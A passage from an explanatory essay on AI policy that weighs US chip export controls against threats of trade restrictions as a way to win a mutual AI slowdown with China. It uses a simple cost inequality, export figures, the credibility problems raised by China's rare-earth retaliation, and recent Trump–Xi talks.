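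A consistent embargo might have done much better, and we may yet learn from the November rule how much rented compute mattered. But an outside power may be unable to do much better than this. A decision to tighten has to survive lobbying by chip makers, the wish for a trade deal and a change of president, much as CoCom's lists had to survive its members' interests.

### Threatening trade to win a slowdown

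A government could also threaten to make a rival poorer unless both countries agree to limit AI. If they agree, it would leave the rival's income alone.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib published *How to Make an AI Deal With China* in October 2026, shortly after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. They argued that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual slowdown. Anthropic, according to Rhodium Group, thinks the United States can risk slowing its own development only if strict controls slow China too. Unlike a mutual deal, that plan does not require China's consent.

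Let *R* be what the Chinese government expects to gain from continuing the race, *P* what it expects from a mutual slowdown, and *t* what the threatened trade limits would cost it. It should agree when

*P* > *R* − *t*.

We can roughly estimate *t*. China exported about $420 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, about 2% of its output. Losing all that trade would cost it less than 2%, since exporters would sell some of the goods elsewhere and some of their value comes from imported parts. In the ten-year example, a cap on stronger models cost about 3% of output if those models would have added only half a point to yearly growth. So even a government with modest hopes for AI might refuse the cap if the United States made the threat alone. If the European Union joined, the exports at risk would be about 5% of Chinese output, and the threat might be enough. Goldstein and Salib would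 then need the kind of coalition that was hard to hold together under CoCom.

If the Chinese government expects explosive growth, no trade threat comes close to outweighing the gain from racing. In that version of the example, the cap cost the equivalent of 64% of the capped world's output. But *R* is the gain China expects from a race it might lose. A government that thinks the United States would reach superintelligence first, or that nobody could control the result, has less to gain from racing, so a small threat may be enough. The threat would therefore work best on a government that expects little from AI or fears it.

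The threat must also be believable, and recent events make that difficult. China answered Trump's tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which American factories and weapons makers need. According to GZERO Media, the retaliation worked and Trump backed down. Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, featuring former White House China adviser Evan Medeiros, describes how the trade war became a war over supply chains in April 2025. China targeted chokepoints tied to American national security rather than the American economy as a whole. To make a new trade threat believable, the American government would have to show that it could withstand China's retaliation.

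Washington would also have to promise convincingly that the limits would end if China complied, which American officials failed to do with Iraq. Chinese leaders who think Washington wants to hold back their whole economy would expect the limits to stay even if they complied, and earlier chip controls have probably strengthened that belief.

An equal limit on training would let China catch up in models but could still leave it in second place, because the United States would have about six times as many chips. The United States could serve more customers, run more copies of the permitted models and break out faster if the agreement failed. China might therefore insist on a limit on chips as well, or on being allowed to buy more. More Chinese chips would make the deal fairer but also shorten China's breakout time, so inspectors would have to be in place before the chips arrived.

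The two governments are far from negotiating anything like this. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. After the September meeting, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, which the Chinese government confirmed. Neither side announced a limit on training or chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November, two days after BIS released the rule on rented compute.

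American negotiators could offer to relax the chip controls as well as threaten to restrict other trade. On Rhodium's figures, that offer would be worth most to China in the next year or two, because the compute gap is smaller in 2030 than in 2027 in three of the four cases in the table.
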